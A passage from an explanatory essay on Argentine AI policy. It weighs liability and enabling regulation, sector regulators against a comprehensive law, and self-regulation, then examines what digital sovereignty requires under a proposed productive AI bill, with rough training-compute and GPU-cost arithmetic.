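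Suppose a hypothetical start-up expects to earn $300,000 a year before any claims and has a 1 per cent chance each year of seriously harming a patient, and no law sets how much it would owe. If a court would award $1 million, the expected cost is $10,000 a year and the business is worth starting. If the award could be $50 million, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, which is more than the business would earn, so it is not worth starting. Now suppose a regulator requires tests that cost $100,000 a year but cut the chance of harm to 0.2 per cent, and the law caps damages at $10 million. The expected cost of claims is then $20,000 a year, and the firm can count on about $180,000 a year, so it is more willing to open even though it has more rules to follow.

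But under the cap, if a patient suffers $15 million of harm, somebody other than the company bears the last $5 million. The example also exaggerates the danger to the founders, because the owners of a limited company usually lose only what they put in if it goes bankrupt. The argument is stronger for the start-up's customers and insurers. A court can reach a hospital's buildings and savings, so the hospital's lawyers may refuse to let it buy an AI diagnosis service until they know who pays for a mistake.

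Levy Yeyati had been making this case for some time. *AI regulation* (2025), a primer for Latin American lawmakers that he wrote with Ángeles Cortesi, classifies governments' approaches and offers guidelines for flexible rules. His paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025), compares the European Union's comprehensive, risk-based approach with the sector-by-sector approach of the United States, and argues that well-designed rules speed up adoption. In *Regulating AI on Latin America's Terms*, an article for a general audience, he warns that the region must develop its own governance or become "a regulatory colony of Silicon Valley and Brussels".

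At the summit he added that companies themselves are asking for regulation, and some are. Marina Bericua, a director at Microsoft Argentina, said at an earlier event that good regulation can generate adoption, according to El Cronista's *Milei busca convertir a Argentina en un polo de IA*. But Microsoft's view is weak evidence of what a start-up wants. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, so $100,000 of testing is trivial for a multinational but a third of the earnings of the firm in the example. Large companies may welcome rules partly because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. An enabling regulator would have to keep the tests cheap, or scale them to the danger, to avoid protecting established firms.

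The Milei government's plan is based on a different view, that other countries regulate too heavily and Argentina can attract investment by having fewer rules. The two views can both be right because they concern different businesses. A company building a data centre poses little risk to patients and mostly wants land, electricity and quick permits, while a company that diagnoses illness needs to know what it will owe if a diagnosis is wrong.

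Even for data centres, a friendly government has not been enough so far. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a huge centre in Patagonia, and Milei's office celebrated it. *Chau GPT?* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reported that nobody had presented the project to the government by late May 2026. Large projects are often slow for reasons unrelated to AI rules, so the delay is weak evidence against light regulation, but it suggests that light rules alone won't bring the investment.

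People who want rules also disagree about who should write them. Valerio Adrián Anacleto argues for using the regulators that already supervise particular sectors, because they can act sooner and more precisely than a general law. Anacleto (2026), *Regular la IA no es frenar, es poner semáforos para poder acelerar*, compares regulation to traffic lights that let drivers go faster. By contrast, a bill in Congress, the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* (national sovereign AI law), would set up one comprehensive framework for developing, adopting, regulating and supervising AI.

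Levy Yeyati's telemedicine example suits Anacleto's approach well, because health authorities already know how to judge whether a treatment is safe. General-purpose chatbots do not fit it well, because people ask the same chatbot about rashes, loans and divorces, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for the product. Sector regulators could start now with medical and financial services, but someone would still have to deal with the general models those services run on.

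Self-regulation, in which companies write and police their own rules, is the main alternative to both. El Cronista reports that speakers at the earlier event discussed it at length, and notes that it would fit Milei's rhetoric. The slowdown that Amodei proposed shows its weakness. Suppose two companies both believe that a pause would be safer. If only one pauses, it loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to continue regardless of what the other does. A promise to pause is worth little unless each can check on the other and punish it for cheating. Experts told La Nación that such proposals would be very hard to carry out, and the newspaper lists competition, a reluctant US government and geopolitics among the obstacles.

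Self-regulation works better when a company suffers from its own mistakes, for example when a bank loses customers after its chatbot gives bad advice. It works worst when the harm falls on people who never chose the product.

On the panel, Yankelevich was more cutting about self-regulation than Levy Yeyati, according to Canal-AR. This comparison of tone doesn't establish what rules he would prefer or whether he shares Levy Yeyati's confidence in enabling regulation. The 2025 survey he co-wrote found that most Argentines favoured rules for AI, but that doesn't establish his own view.

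### Digital sovereignty

Yankelevich told Canal-AR in June that a country has real digital sovereignty when it has trained people and local expertise, and that without them "the rest is useless".

Suppose a ministry buys an AI system to sort applications for disability benefits. If its staff understand such systems, they can test it on a thousand old applications, find which kinds it gets wrong and demand changes. If the supplier refuses or doubles the price, they can switch to another model, perhaps one that anyone can download and run. A ministry without such staff has to believe what the supplier tells it, even if the server is in Buenos Aires and the data never leave the country. Good engineers can also learn to use new equipment as the old quickly becomes outdated.

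Luis Papagni, who campaigns for governments to take up digital sovereignty, puts more weight on who owns the technology. In an interview for Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 23* (2026), he says that states must protect their own digital assets and look after their citizens online, and should discuss why they use foreign platforms instead of local ones. *Inteligencias artificiales, sus políticas y regulaciones y los criterios de soberanía tecnológica* (2026), a SADIO conference paper, similarly examines whether AI policies protect national and provincial interests and whose values and models they follow. A ministry with excellent engineers could still fall short by both standards if a foreign company owned all the technology it ran.

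The fullest list of what sovereignty might require is in another bill in Congress, the *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva*, or productive AI law. Under its second article, technological sovereignty in AI comprises five things:

- the capacity to develop, train and run national foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, without depending exclusively on foreign suppliers
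- control over the strategic national data that go into them
- enough computing and cloud infrastructure on Argentine soil
- the capacity to design specialised AI chips
- the training of people who can sustain all this in the long term

The bill sets targets for much of this. Argentina would have at least 2,000 of the latest graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, within two years of the law taking effect. It would have 10,000 within five years and 30,000 within ten. A national cloud would have at least one working site within two years, and a chip design centre would open within three. Farm, satellite, genetic, energy and public health records would count as strategic data, which registered Argentine researchers and companies could use for free. Foreign organisations would need a licence or a reciprocal arrangement, and nobody could send the data abroad in bulk without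 permission.

Under the bill, the authorities could still rent foreign cloud services when local capacity ran out, and foreign factories would make the chips that Argentines designed. The bill also provides for scholarships in chip design, a national talent programme and at least five research centres that would train specialists.

The bill is compatible with Yankelevich's claim that everything else is useless without expertise. It conflicts with his view only if he also means that trained people are enough, or that they should come first when money is short. The first half of his statement can be read that way, but the second half implies only that trained people are necessary.

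Rough arithmetic supports his order of priorities. Training a model takes about `6 × N × D` operations, where `N` is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and `D` is the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from. One of the bill's criteria for a foundation model is training on at least a trillion tokens. At that threshold, a fairly small model with seven billion parameters would need about 4 × 10²² operations. A good recent GPU performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the 2,000 GPUs in the two-year target could train the model in about 15 hours. With that much equipment, the shortage is of people who know how to collect the text, run the training and fix the result.

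The bill calls for a cluster able to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, by the fifth year, but it would require the whole country to have only 10,000 GPUs by then. Competing with the leading laboratories would be hard at that scale, since the American company xAI already had 100,000 GPUs in a single cluster in 2024. Newer chips will be faster, but competitors will have them too. At around $30,000 each, 30,000 GPUs would cost about $900 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Each chip would cost about as much as a year of a well-funded doctorate, so buying the machines before finding the people to use them would be expensive.

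But expertise also depends on computing, since engineers cannot train many models without hardware. Yankelevich could answer that a country can rent computing by the hour, while local expertise takes years to build. Papagni would presumably object that renting from a foreign company is the dependence that sovereignty is meant to end. Whether that objection holds depends on how easily the country can leave its supplier. Renting does little harm while many suppliers compete and good models are free to download. It is dangerous if a few companies control the supply, or if their governments can cut it off, as the United States did in 2022 when it restricted China's access to advanced chips. A modest amount of public computing would be sensible insurance against that, and far cheaper than trying to match the frontier.

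Another difficulty with resting sovereignty on people is that, unlike data centres, they can move abroad, as Yankelevich knows from experience. ESLAI gave Argentina the kind of expertise he has in mind, but many of its graduates left and stayed away. His diaspora network may recover some of the lost knowledge, but advice from a distance is a poor substitute for having experts present when a ministry chooses a supplier. Keeping experts in Argentina takes salaries, interesting work and probably some computing power, so a policy that starts with skills soon needs part of what the bill proposes.

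Regional cooperation might make this affordable. At a November 2025 session of LACIGF, the Latin American and Caribbean internet governance forum, participants agreed that local AI needs sustained public investment and cooperation on infrastructure, data, talent and computing. According to LACIGF's *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual*, they also accepted that no country in the region can match the large technological powers on its own. Sharing a computing centre with Brazil or Chile would give Argentina less control than owning one, but it would give Argentine researchers a better reason to stay in the region.
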